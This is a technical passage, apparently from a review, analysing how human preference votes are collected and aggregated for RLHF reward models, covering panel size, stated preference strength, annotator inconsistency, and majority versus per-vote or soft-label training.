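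These guarantees are of little use for panels of five. The error bound is π/n plus a term for the limited number of items, so for five votes it is at least 0.63. That is a weaker guarantee than guessing p = 0.5 for every pair, which is never wrong by more than 0.5. The method may do much better on real data than in the worst case, but no method can guarantee an error below 1/(4n), which is 0.05 for five votes.

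### Asking annotators how strong their preference is

Annotators can also report how strong their preference is, which gives some information even with one vote per pair. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better/unsure".

Words such as "better" may not mean the same thing to every annotator. Wang and colleagues hired two vendors for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, with peaks near "better" in each direction, while overall preferences on the pairs Translated handled clustered around zero. The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, but Translated's pairs were also in other languages and may have come from easier prompts.

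Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength in money. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation can make labelers comparable. The labelers reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing a winner.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on these amounts and another on the choices alone. On held-out pairs, the first model's reward gaps predicted willingness to pay with 56% lower squared error. This supports their claim that choices omit information about intensity, but the comparison favours the first model, which was trained to minimize that same error. The second model's Bradley–Terry gaps are in log odds, so a mismatch of units could account for part of the difference.

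In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) avoid rating scales by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, training pushes the gap between A and B above the gap between C and D. One version of the method predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline. But its strength labels came from language models' scores, so the experiment does not show whether people can make such comparisons reliably.

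### HelpSteer2-Preference and its loss functions

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested in *HelpSteer2-Preference* what annotators' stated strength of preference adds to a reward model. Three to five annotators judged each pair on the scale used in HelpSteer3-Preference, which offers "slightly better", "better" and "much better" for each response. As in that dataset, the overall score is the rounded average of the three most similar scores. The researchers dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three scores spanned more than two points, then the 22% with an overall score of zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

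Under these rules, the scores kept for each remaining pair all favour the same response. Three annotators who disagree about which response is better can stay within the two-point limit only if each rated their preferred response "slightly better". This gives a 2–1 vote that rounds to zero, so the pair is removed.

The full panel may still have been divided. If three annotators find A slightly better and two find B much better, the procedure keeps the three who agree and records a slight preference for A. Filtering also explains much of the dataset's apparent reliability. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.878 after both filters.

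Wang and colleagues compared three loss functions, where g is the chosen response's reward minus the other's and m is the overall strength, from 1 to 3:

- Regular: −log σ(g)
- Margin: −log σ(g − m)
- Scaled: −m log σ(g)

The margin loss from *Llama 2* requires a wider gap for a stronger preference. For a "much better" pair, a gap of 3 gives the same loss, 0.69, as a gap of zero in the regular version. Gaps of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to population shares of 73%, 88% and 95%, so using these margins amounts to guessing how stated strength translates into log odds.

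The scaled loss counts a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. This affects how the network compromises between pairs but doesn't set a target for any gap. If a developer applied the loss to individual votes, the gap would reflect both the share of votes and the strength of each preference. With three "slightly better" votes for A and two "much better" votes for B, the gap that minimizes the loss would be log(3/6), or −0.69, which puts B ahead.

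| Loss | Reward model from scratch | Reward model after training on helpfulness scores | DPO model on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

The first two columns give accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. The scaled loss did best in both, beating the regular loss by 1.2 and 1.0 points. With training from scratch, it gained about 3 points each on the hard chat and safety questions but lost about 2 on reasoning.

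With 2,985 test questions, sampling error on each score is roughly half a point, so the improvement is plausible but small. The improvement hardly carried over to language models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). Their scores on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, differed by at most 0.3 points, with margins of error near 3. Wang and colleagues still kept the scaled loss for HelpSteer3-Preference.

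For each comparison, the scores used in training all had the same direction, so m reflects only how strongly the three annotators felt. The experiment suggests that this intensity is useful to a reward model, but it cannot show whether it is a good substitute for the vote share.

### Does stated strength predict how others vote?

If annotators say "much better" mainly when nearly everyone would agree with them, one person's answer could partly replace a larger panel. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3-Preference. They set aside one annotator's vote, kept the cases where the remaining annotators agreed on a winner, and checked whether the vote they had set aside matched. It matched in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases where the others' average preference strength was at most 1.5, and in all 3,929 cases where the average was higher.

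HelpSteer3-Preference's filter guarantees the 100% figure, because it applies the same two-point limit to the spread of the three scores it keeps. If either remaining annotator chose "better" or "much better", a vote for the other response would be at least three points away, and the pair would be excluded. The counts fit this explanation. They match 2,349 unanimous panels of three and 118 panels with a single dissenter, and all 118 dissents fall in the low-strength group. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their result holds only where the remaining annotators agree, but because of the filter, the result barely tests stated strength.

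*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses a narrower question, whether the same person would make the same choice again. Ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only "much better" pairs to train and test their reward model.

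The 15-point difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is small. If the 75 judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −7 to 37 points. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so 59% is further above chance than it looks.

*Llama 2* provides indirect support from a much larger dataset. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs in its test set, 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better/unsure". Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the responses were more distinct. One would expect this pattern if stated strength rises with the population share, although subtle differences may also be harder for the model to learn.

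A direct test would compare one annotator's stated preference strength with the other annotators' votes on complete panels, before any filtering. The individual MultiPref annotations that Zhang and colleagues released would allow this because they include three other votes for every stated preference.

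## Whether a close vote reflects error, indifference or opposed preferences

When 60% of a population would choose A, the Bradley–Terry model puts A's reward 0.41 above B's, whatever the reason for the disagreement. The other 40% may have misread the responses, seen hardly any difference between them, or wanted something else. A developer should respond to error by paying for more careful votes, to indifference by treating the responses as nearly equal, and to opposed preferences by deciding whose preference the model should follow.

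### Three populations with the same votes

Imagine three populations that judge the same pair:

- **Careless voters.** A is clearly better, and everyone who reads both responses chooses it. But people read carefully only 20% of the time and otherwise pick at random, so A gets 20% of the votes plus half of the remaining 80%.
- **Voters who barely see a difference.** Everyone reads carefully, but the responses are so similar that each person would choose A only 60% of the time if asked repeatedly.
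- **Two camps.** Sixty percent of people always choose A and 40% always choose B.

A panel of five from any of these populations splits 3–2 for A about 35% of the time and 3–2 for B about 23% of the time. Every other split also has the same probability in all three populations, because each panel member is a random person who votes once and has a 60% chance of choosing A. A panel of 1,000 would estimate the 60% more precisely but wouldn't show which population it was drawn from. Collecting votes on more pairs doesn't help either if the votes are anonymous. The methods of Tian and colleagues estimate how p, the chance of a vote for A, varies across pairs, and p is the same in all three cases.

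The right reward gap differs between the populations, however. The careless annotators would all agree if they read carefully, so a gap of 0.41 is far too small for their population.

### Extra data that can separate them

The table shows what a developer could expect to see in each population after collecting more than one anonymous vote per person.

| Extra data | Careless voters | Voters who barely see a difference | Two camps |
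|---|---|---|---|
| The same person judges the pair twice | Same choice 52% of the time | Same choice 52% of the time | Same choice every time |
| A tie option | Some ties, by chance | Many ties | Few ties |
| Stated strength | Scattered answers, with extra "much better" votes for A | "Slightly better" in both directions | "Much better" in both directions |
| The same person's votes on other pairs | Wrong on about 40% of pairs with an obvious answer | Right on obvious pairs | Right on obvious pairs, and the same people side together on similar ones |

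Having annotators judge the same pair twice reveals opposed preferences but cannot distinguish carelessness from indifference. If careless and indifferent annotators each have a 60% chance of choosing A each time, two answers from the same person match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, in both groups. Telling the groups apart would require a tie option or some pairs with obvious answers.

Two different people also agree 52% of the time in all three populations. Comparing this rate with how often people agree with themselves therefore isolates lasting differences between people:

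self-agreement − agreement between two people = 2 × variance, across people, of the chance of choosing A

The difference is zero for the careless and indifferent populations and 48 percentage points for the two camps. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer. Remembering it would make them look more consistent than they are.

Annotators are far from perfectly consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again three days later in 68% of 75 comparisons. Differences between people cannot explain the changes, because the study compared each participant only with themselves.

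Forced choices can also hide that people find both responses acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) let participants in Malaysia select more than one response. On 79% of 107 prompts, each judged by three people, a majority supported at least two responses. The study had only 20 participants, and a majority could be just two people, but the result suggests that some splits come from having to choose between two acceptable responses.

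Knowing who cast each vote also shows whether the camps match known groups, such as experts and crowdworkers.

### Reasons for disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues examined the responses themselves to find out why annotators disagreed. They call a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are diverging. The definition excludes pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent.

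The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
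| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. An underspecified HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server, and the other imitates its command line.

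Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, with more than 75% influenced by factors such as complexity, length or how annotators read an unclear prompt. This fits opposed preferences better than error. However, the researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. Responses also differ in length on many pairs where annotators agree, so without the same analysis of those pairs it is hard to know how often length caused the disagreement. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 on both datasets.

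The list also has no category for carelessness. "Errors" refers to false or broken responses whose faults some annotators missed or considered less serious. A researcher can't detect a random click by reading the two responses, so they would probably attribute the split to some visible difference between the responses.

### How reward models score diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can detect these disagreements. They trained Bradley–Terry models from Meta's open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and others on every vote. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

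| Type of test pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

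On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about diverging pairs as about pairs without opposition. Its average confidence of 79.8% exceeds the 75% majority in a 3–1 vote, the most lopsided split a diverging MultiPref pair can have. Training on every vote lowered confidence by about 12 or 13 points on both kinds of pair, so confidence still did not distinguish them. On HelpSteer2, confidence was lower for diverging pairs than for pairs without opposition, but only by 3 to 4 points.

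On MultiPref, a language model acting as a judge was also about as likely to name a winner when annotators preferred opposite responses (74% of pairs) as when they did not (73%).

Zhang and colleagues trained models to detect disagreement by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, so a response that some people love and others dislike can have a middling mean and a large variance. The difference between two responses' rewards therefore also has a distribution. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted probabilities of these answers to the annotators' actual answers.

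Another version, used only for HelpSteer2, predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It flags the response as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

The researchers measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair without such disagreement, so guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 when a smaller reward gap was treated as a sign of disagreement. The mean-and-variance model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the score-predicting model reached 0.648. The best result on each dataset beat the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels by about 0.16. The mean-and-variance model was also as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models at predicting individual votes.

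With roughly 500 test pairs per dataset, the sampling error on each AUROC is about 0.03 to 0.04, so the improvement is probably real. But at an AUROC of 0.615, the model still ranks a positive and a negative example in the wrong order nearly four times in ten. A large predicted variance also doesn't show why annotators disagreed, because careless votes and opposed preferences spread out the labels in much the same way.

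### Evidence that annotators contradict themselves

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether votes express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, a political scientist who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost uncorrelated. Some people had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment.

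An analysis of PRISM found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same model's response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. It classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misunderstandings or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One participant rated a standard reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the participant had in mind.

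These cases show that annotators contradict themselves, but not how often, because the cases exclude repeats with consistent ratings. The paper reports an inconsistency rate of 19.9% for PRISM, but that rate compares ratings for similar prompts even when the responses differ and may deserve different ratings. More than half of the 136 inconsistencies disappear when the responses must also match.

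In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings for these two prompts were 80 and 65, so the wording had a consistent effect as well as a random one. Some people may have thought maximizing power sounded less malicious.

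Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items again. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15–20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but too few to separate 80% consistency from 90%.

Asking annotators to label the same pair again would not reveal that they interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may give the same answer every time. They would appear to have opposed preferences even if they would agree once the question was clear.

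### Do 18.6% of harm labels flip?

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They sorted the prompts into harm themes, keeping only the theme labels on which three language models agreed.
2. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that annotator's ratings. A high ratio counts as inconsistent.
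3. They split the annotators at the median ratio.
4. They repeatedly drew panels of five from all annotators and from each half, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50.

Panels drawn from the consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels produced by panels drawn from all annotators, or only 11%. Panels drawn from the inconsistent half flipped 11. Adding the two counts gives 28, which is 18.7% of 150 and may be the source of the reported figure, but 11 of those flips came from removing the *consistent* annotators.

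The ratio also doesn't measure whether people would give the same answer twice. It is high for someone who rates mild and severe requests on the same theme very differently, and low for someone who rates them all 90. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should often give different ratings within a theme.

Filtering by this ratio also selects stricter people, since the consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. A stricter panel will flip borderline labels whether or not it is more reliable, and Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to be near the middle of the harm range. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would have shown how many labels flip by chance. If 100 people are evenly divided on a prompt, the share of a random half who call it harmful will typically be about 5 points away from 50%.

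The experiment shows that a label can depend on who is in the pool, but not that the flipped labels were wrong. It concerns ratings of single prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings as evidence of real differences between people. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But these and other traits explained little of the variance, only 2.3% on their own and 6.9% with their interactions.

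### One policy for people who want different things

Even if a close vote comes from opposed preferences, a developer may still want a single model that answers everyone in the same way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that this model should maximise the average reward across the different types of user.

Shirali and colleagues assume that each type of annotator has its own rewards and that its members choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. They require that adding the same amount to all of one type's rewards not change which response the combined reward ranks higher, because votes determine only the gaps between a type's rewards.

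Suppose one type gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0, while an equally common type gives A 0 and B 1. Choosing the response with the higher minimum reward gives a tie, since the minimum is 0 for both. But if the first type's rewards all rise by 5, the minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. The average favours A by 0.5 in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet their requirement. Giving everyone equal weight makes the weighted sum an average.

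Pooled votes don't determine the average reward gap across annotators. If every annotator has a gap of 0.41 in favour of A, A gets 60% of the votes. A also gets 60% if 70% of annotators choose it about 85% of the time (a gap of 1.76) and the other 30% choose it 1% of the time (a gap of −4.60). In the second case the average gap is −0.15, so B has the higher average reward although A wins the vote. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of how rewards produce choices, even unlimited anonymous votes cannot distinguish such cases.

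They also show what training on pooled votes does instead. It ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. In one of their examples, three equally common types of reader judge summaries:

| Summary | Readers who like long summaries | Readers who like short summaries | Readers who slightly prefer medium ones | Average reward |
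|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary wins 50.3% of votes against either alternative, so training on votes ranks it first even though its average reward is the lowest. Some developers might want that result, because the medium summary is nobody's least favourite. Maximizing the lowest reward across types would also choose it. The proof rules out that method only because comparisons don't reveal each type's overall level of reward, so absolute ratings on a scale shared by everyone could make the method usable.

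Learning the average reward requires information about annotators, and the easiest to collect is which pairs of votes came from the same person. A model trained on these pairs can estimate how likely one person is to choose A twice, which gives the same variance between people as repeat judgments do. Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct direct preference optimization. In a small simulation, the correction brought the policy closer to the one with the highest average reward.

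If every type votes on every comparison, unanimous votes are enough to learn the average reward. The odds of all types choosing A rather than all choosing B depend on the sum of their reward gaps. In the summary example, all three types choose long over medium 6.9% of the time and medium over long 2.5% of the time, which correctly favours long. The other 91% of votes are split and go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and recovers the best policy must discard all split votes. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores makes use of the split votes but takes more resources.

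One simulation tested the unanimous-vote method on real chatbot responses, using three types of simulated user who differed only in the response length they liked. A reward model trained on anonymous votes agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous votes. The simulation produced unanimous votes by redrawing all three choices until they matched, which took far more votes and might never work with real people who hold firm opinions.

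A more basic objection is that the average compares rewards between people, but the size of a person's reward gap can be inferred from votes only through how consistently they choose. Someone who picks A 99% of the time adds a gap of 4.60 to the average, and someone who picks it 60% of the time adds 0.41, even if the second person cares more and reads less carefully. In the two-camp population, everyone is perfectly consistent, so the gaps are infinite and have no average.

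Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine rewards is a social and political choice, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They note that in some cases people may not have a reward function. They regard the resulting policy as a practical tool that should not be taken to represent what its users collectively want.

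## Training on the majority label, on every vote or on the vote share

Most preference datasets don't include the repeat judgments or annotator identities that would explain a close vote. A developer who has only the vote counts can train on the majority label, on every vote or on the vote share. Training on every vote produces almost the same reward model as training on the share, while training on the majority label produces one with wider gaps between rewards.

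### Why votes and vote shares have the same target

Suppose k of n annotators chose A. Per-vote training adds up n losses:

−k log σ(g) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(g))

A soft label of k/n gives a single loss:

−(k/n) log σ(g) − (1 − k/n) log(1 − σ(g))

The first expression is exactly n times the second. The slopes with respect to the reward gap g are therefore

- Every vote: n(σ(g) − k/n)
- Vote share: σ(g) − k/n
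- Majority label for A: σ(g) − 1

Training widens the gap in A's favour when the slope is negative and narrows it when the slope is positive. The table gives the slopes for two votes.

| Vote and current gap | Every vote | Vote share | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2, gap of 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 3–2, gap of 0.41 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 3–2, gap of 1 | +0.66 | +0.13 | −0.27 |
| 5–0, gap of 0 | −2.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

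For a 3–2 vote, training on every vote or on the vote share stops widening the gap at 0.41 and narrows it if it is larger. With a majority label, the slope of the loss is always negative, so training keeps widening the gap. At any given gap, that slope is the same for a 3–2 vote as for a 5–0 vote.

The factor of n matters only when panel sizes differ. If every pair has five votes, a developer can cancel the factor with a smaller learning rate. In a dataset that mixes single votes with panels of five, per-vote training gives each five-vote pair five times the weight of a single-vote pair. This weighting is reasonable if annotators vote independently, because five votes measure the population share more precisely than one. If annotators share mistakes, larger panels get too much weight. Multiplying each soft-label loss by n reproduces per-vote training, and dividing each vote's loss by n reproduces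 soft labels.

A developer can also draw one vote at random each time a pair comes up in training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) points out that this has the same expected objective as a soft label. But the individual steps are noisier. For a 3–2 vote at a gap of 0.41, the soft label gives a slope of zero, while a randomly drawn vote gives a slope of −0.4 three times in five and +0.6 two times in five. These average to zero, but two training runs with the same target can still produce different models.

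### How majority labels widen the gap

The majority label for a single pair shows which response won, but not the size of the gap. The model learns the size by fitting many pairs at once. Suppose a dataset has thousands of pairs that the network treats as similar, and 60% of people prefer A in each. The correct gap is 0.41. If one person judges each pair, 60% of the labels favour A, and the model learns that gap.

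If three people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority label, A wins when all three choose it (21.6% of pairs) or exactly two do (43.2%). A therefore gets 64.8% of the labels, and the model learns a gap of log(0.648/0.352), or 0.61.

| Panel size | Labels naming A when p = 60% | Gap learned when p = 60% | Gap learned when p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.61 | 2.15 |
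| 5 | 68.3% | 0.77 | 2.79 |
| 7 | 71.0% | 0.90 | 3.37 |

Larger panels make the learned preference look stronger even though nobody's opinion has changed. With panels of 101, A would win on about 98% of pairs and the gap would be about 3.8. The model would correctly predict such a panel's majority choice but greatly overstate the chance that any one person prefers A.

Keeping only unanimous pairs widens the gap even more. The odds that a unanimous panel chose A rather than B are (p/(1 − p))^n, so the learned gap is n times the correct one. At p = 60%, the learned gap is 1.22 for panels of three and 2.03 for panels of five.

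Majority labels cause a further problem when panel sizes vary within a dataset. If one pair has a single vote and another has five, their labels imply different gaps even when the same share of people prefers A in both pairs.

### A general theory of majority labels

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, study in general what happens when a model learns from majority labels. They treat each example as a list of numbers, called features, and have labelers choose between two answers. The probability of each answer is the logistic function of a weighted sum of the features. Labelers vote independently and all use the same weights. For preference labels, an example would be a pair of responses and the weighted sum would be the reward gap.

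The direction of the weight vector determines which response wins each comparison, and its length determines how wide the gaps between scores are. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, training on every label recovers both. If the features follow a normal distribution, training on majority labels recovers the direction but multiplies the length by a factor that grows in proportion to √n.

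The square root appears because random variation in a vote count grows with the square root of panel size. When the gap g is small, the population share is about ½ + g/4. Out of n votes, A gets on average about ng/4 more than half, and random variation is typically about √n/2 votes. The ratio of these is g√n/2, so A's chance of winning depends on g only through g√n. A panel's majority therefore behaves roughly like one annotator for whom the gap is √n times as wide, up to a constant.

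For close pairs, the exact multipliers are 1.5 for a panel of three, 1.9 for five and 2.2 for seven. They are larger for lopsided pairs. With a panel of five, the learned gap is 2.0 times the correct one at an 80% share and 2.3 times at 95%.

A developer who knows the panel size n and trusts the logistic curve could correct for this by fitting the probability that a majority of the n annotators chooses A. Without that knowledge, the developer cannot recover the length of the weights, because Cheng and colleagues prove that weights of any length can produce the same majority labels when combined with some other panel size and response curve. A developer therefore cannot tell how strong the preferences are from a dataset that contains only majority labels and does not state its panel sizes.

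Majority labels also give a less precise estimate of the direction. With normally distributed features and n votes per example, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/n when training uses every vote. When training uses majority labels, the variance is proportional to 1/√n for large panels, so halving it takes four times as many votes per example instead of twice as many. Majority labels carry little information about examples where one answer almost always wins.

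How much the methods differ depends on how hard the examples are. Training on majority labels does almost as well as training on every vote or on the vote share when nearly all examples are close to evenly split. When few examples are that close, taking the majority can remove every contradiction from the data, so that no finite length of the model's weight vector fits best and training becomes unstable.

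### When the response curve is wrong

These results assume that votes follow the logistic curve. If annotators instead picked at random 10% of the time, even the best response would get only 95% of the votes, no matter how large its advantage, and no logistic curve would fit the shares exactly.

Cheng and colleagues show that the advantage can reverse when the curve is wrong. Under per-vote training, the variance of the direction then stops falling as panels grow, because more votes on the same example cannot remove the mismatch between the predicted and actual shares. With majority labels, the variance still falls in proportion to 1/√n. The majority label depends mainly on whether p is above or below one half, which random clicks do not change. Collecting more examples reduces the variance under either method.

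The reversal matters less for small panels than for large ones. In Cheng and colleagues' formula for per-vote training, the variance depends on the sum of the curve's squared error and the sampling variance of the vote share. If the curve is wrong by 3 percentage points, its squared error is 0.0009. When p is 60%, the share from five votes has a variance of 0.048, more than 50 times as much. The two terms would be equal with a panel of about 270.

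A developer can also estimate the response curve from the data and then train on every label. Cheng and colleagues prove that this restores the 1/n rate if the estimated curve approaches the true one as data accumulate. They obtain a similar result when a separate method estimates each labeler's reliability.

All of this depends on labelers sharing the same weights, which is a strong assumption for preferences. If 60% of people like long answers and 40% like short ones, there is no common direction for either method to recover.

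### Tests on image labels

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on BlueBirds, a set of 108 photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, two similar species, with 39 labels per photograph from online workers. They trained logistic models on features from an existing image-recognition network, using either every label or only the majority label for each photograph. They varied the number of labels per photograph from 1 to 35 and repeated the experiment 100 times. More labels reduced classification errors with both methods. Models trained on every label made fewer errors than models trained on majority labels, and their predicted log odds were closer to the observed ones.

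CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Labelers were unanimous on more than 80% of the photographs, and the two methods gave similar results on the full dataset. The researchers then selected 441 photographs on which at most 90% of labelers agreed, and training on every label again did better on both measures.

In a third test, with simulated labelers, training on every label also beat two established methods that estimate each labeler's reliability. The simulated votes followed the response curve that the model assumed, so this test favoured training on every label.

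These experiments support the theory's predictions about training, but they do not show how much the choice of label matters for reward models. The bird in a photograph belongs to one species whatever the labelers think, whereas a preference between two responses may have no correct answer beyond what people say they prefer.

### The argument for majority labels

The usual argument for majority labels is that votes are noisy, that aggregation removes the noise and that cleaner labels train better models.

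The repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that votes contain noise, but a minority vote can also reflect a real difference in taste. Zhang and colleagues think most disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 reflect such differences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI development, argues that soft labels are a natural choice when the correct label is subjective, because they can preserve valid disagreement.

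Taking the majority vote makes each label more likely to match what most people prefer. But when 60% of people prefer one response, 32% of majority labels from panels of five are still wrong, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest. Developers also do not need to remove noise before training, because the network fits many similar pairs at once and random errors in individual votes tend to cancel out.

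Whether cleaner labels train better models depends on what the developer wants the model to do. If the model only has to pick winners, majority labels can work well, and according to the theory they are the better choice when panels are large and the assumed response curve is wrong. Majority labels are the wrong training target if the model has to predict how many people prefer each response.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft and majority labels on three classification datasets, two of text and one of images. Soft labels gave equal or better accuracy on all three. They also reduced the average mismatch (KL divergence) between the predicted and actual label distributions by 32%. Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target. Because these are classification tasks,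 the result is only indirect evidence about preferences between AI responses.

### Majority labels and the Condorcet winner

Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, offers another defence of majority labels when annotators compare three or more responses to the same prompt. A response is a Condorcet winner if a majority prefers it to each alternative in turn. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on majority labels ranks such a response first, while training on every vote may not.

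Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. The pairwise votes are:

| Comparison | Vote | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | A |
| A against C | 3–2 | A |
| B against C | 5–0 | B |

A is the Condorcet winner, but per-vote training ranks responses by Borda count, which here is the sum of a response's vote shares against the others. A's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and C's is 0.4. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, even though A won their direct comparison.

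Training on majority labels ranks responses by the number of comparisons they win. Xiao and colleagues call this approach Copeland RLHF, after an existing voting rule. A wins two comparisons, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

Training on the majority label discards the vote margins, so A's 3–2 win over B counts as much as B's unanimous win over C. In this example, the three majority labels also fit a single ranking, so widening the gaps between the scores always lowers the loss, and no finite gap is best. B might also be a more sensible choice than A, since every annotator ranked B first or second, while two of the five ranked A last.

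The proof assumes that every annotator has ranked all the responses and that the model can give each response any reward. In practice, one network has to score the responses to every prompt, so the guarantee may not hold exactly. The guarantee also applies to the majority of the panel, which can differ from the majority of the population.

Many public datasets have only two responses per prompt. The response with more than half the votes is then also the one marked as preferred by the majority label, so majority labels have no advantage in finding the Condorcet winner.

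Xiao and colleagues also prove that ordinary training finds the Condorcet winner when exactly one person labels each comparison. Each "majority" is then a single person's vote, so the proof guarantees only that the model is consistent with the recorded labels, which most people might not agree with.

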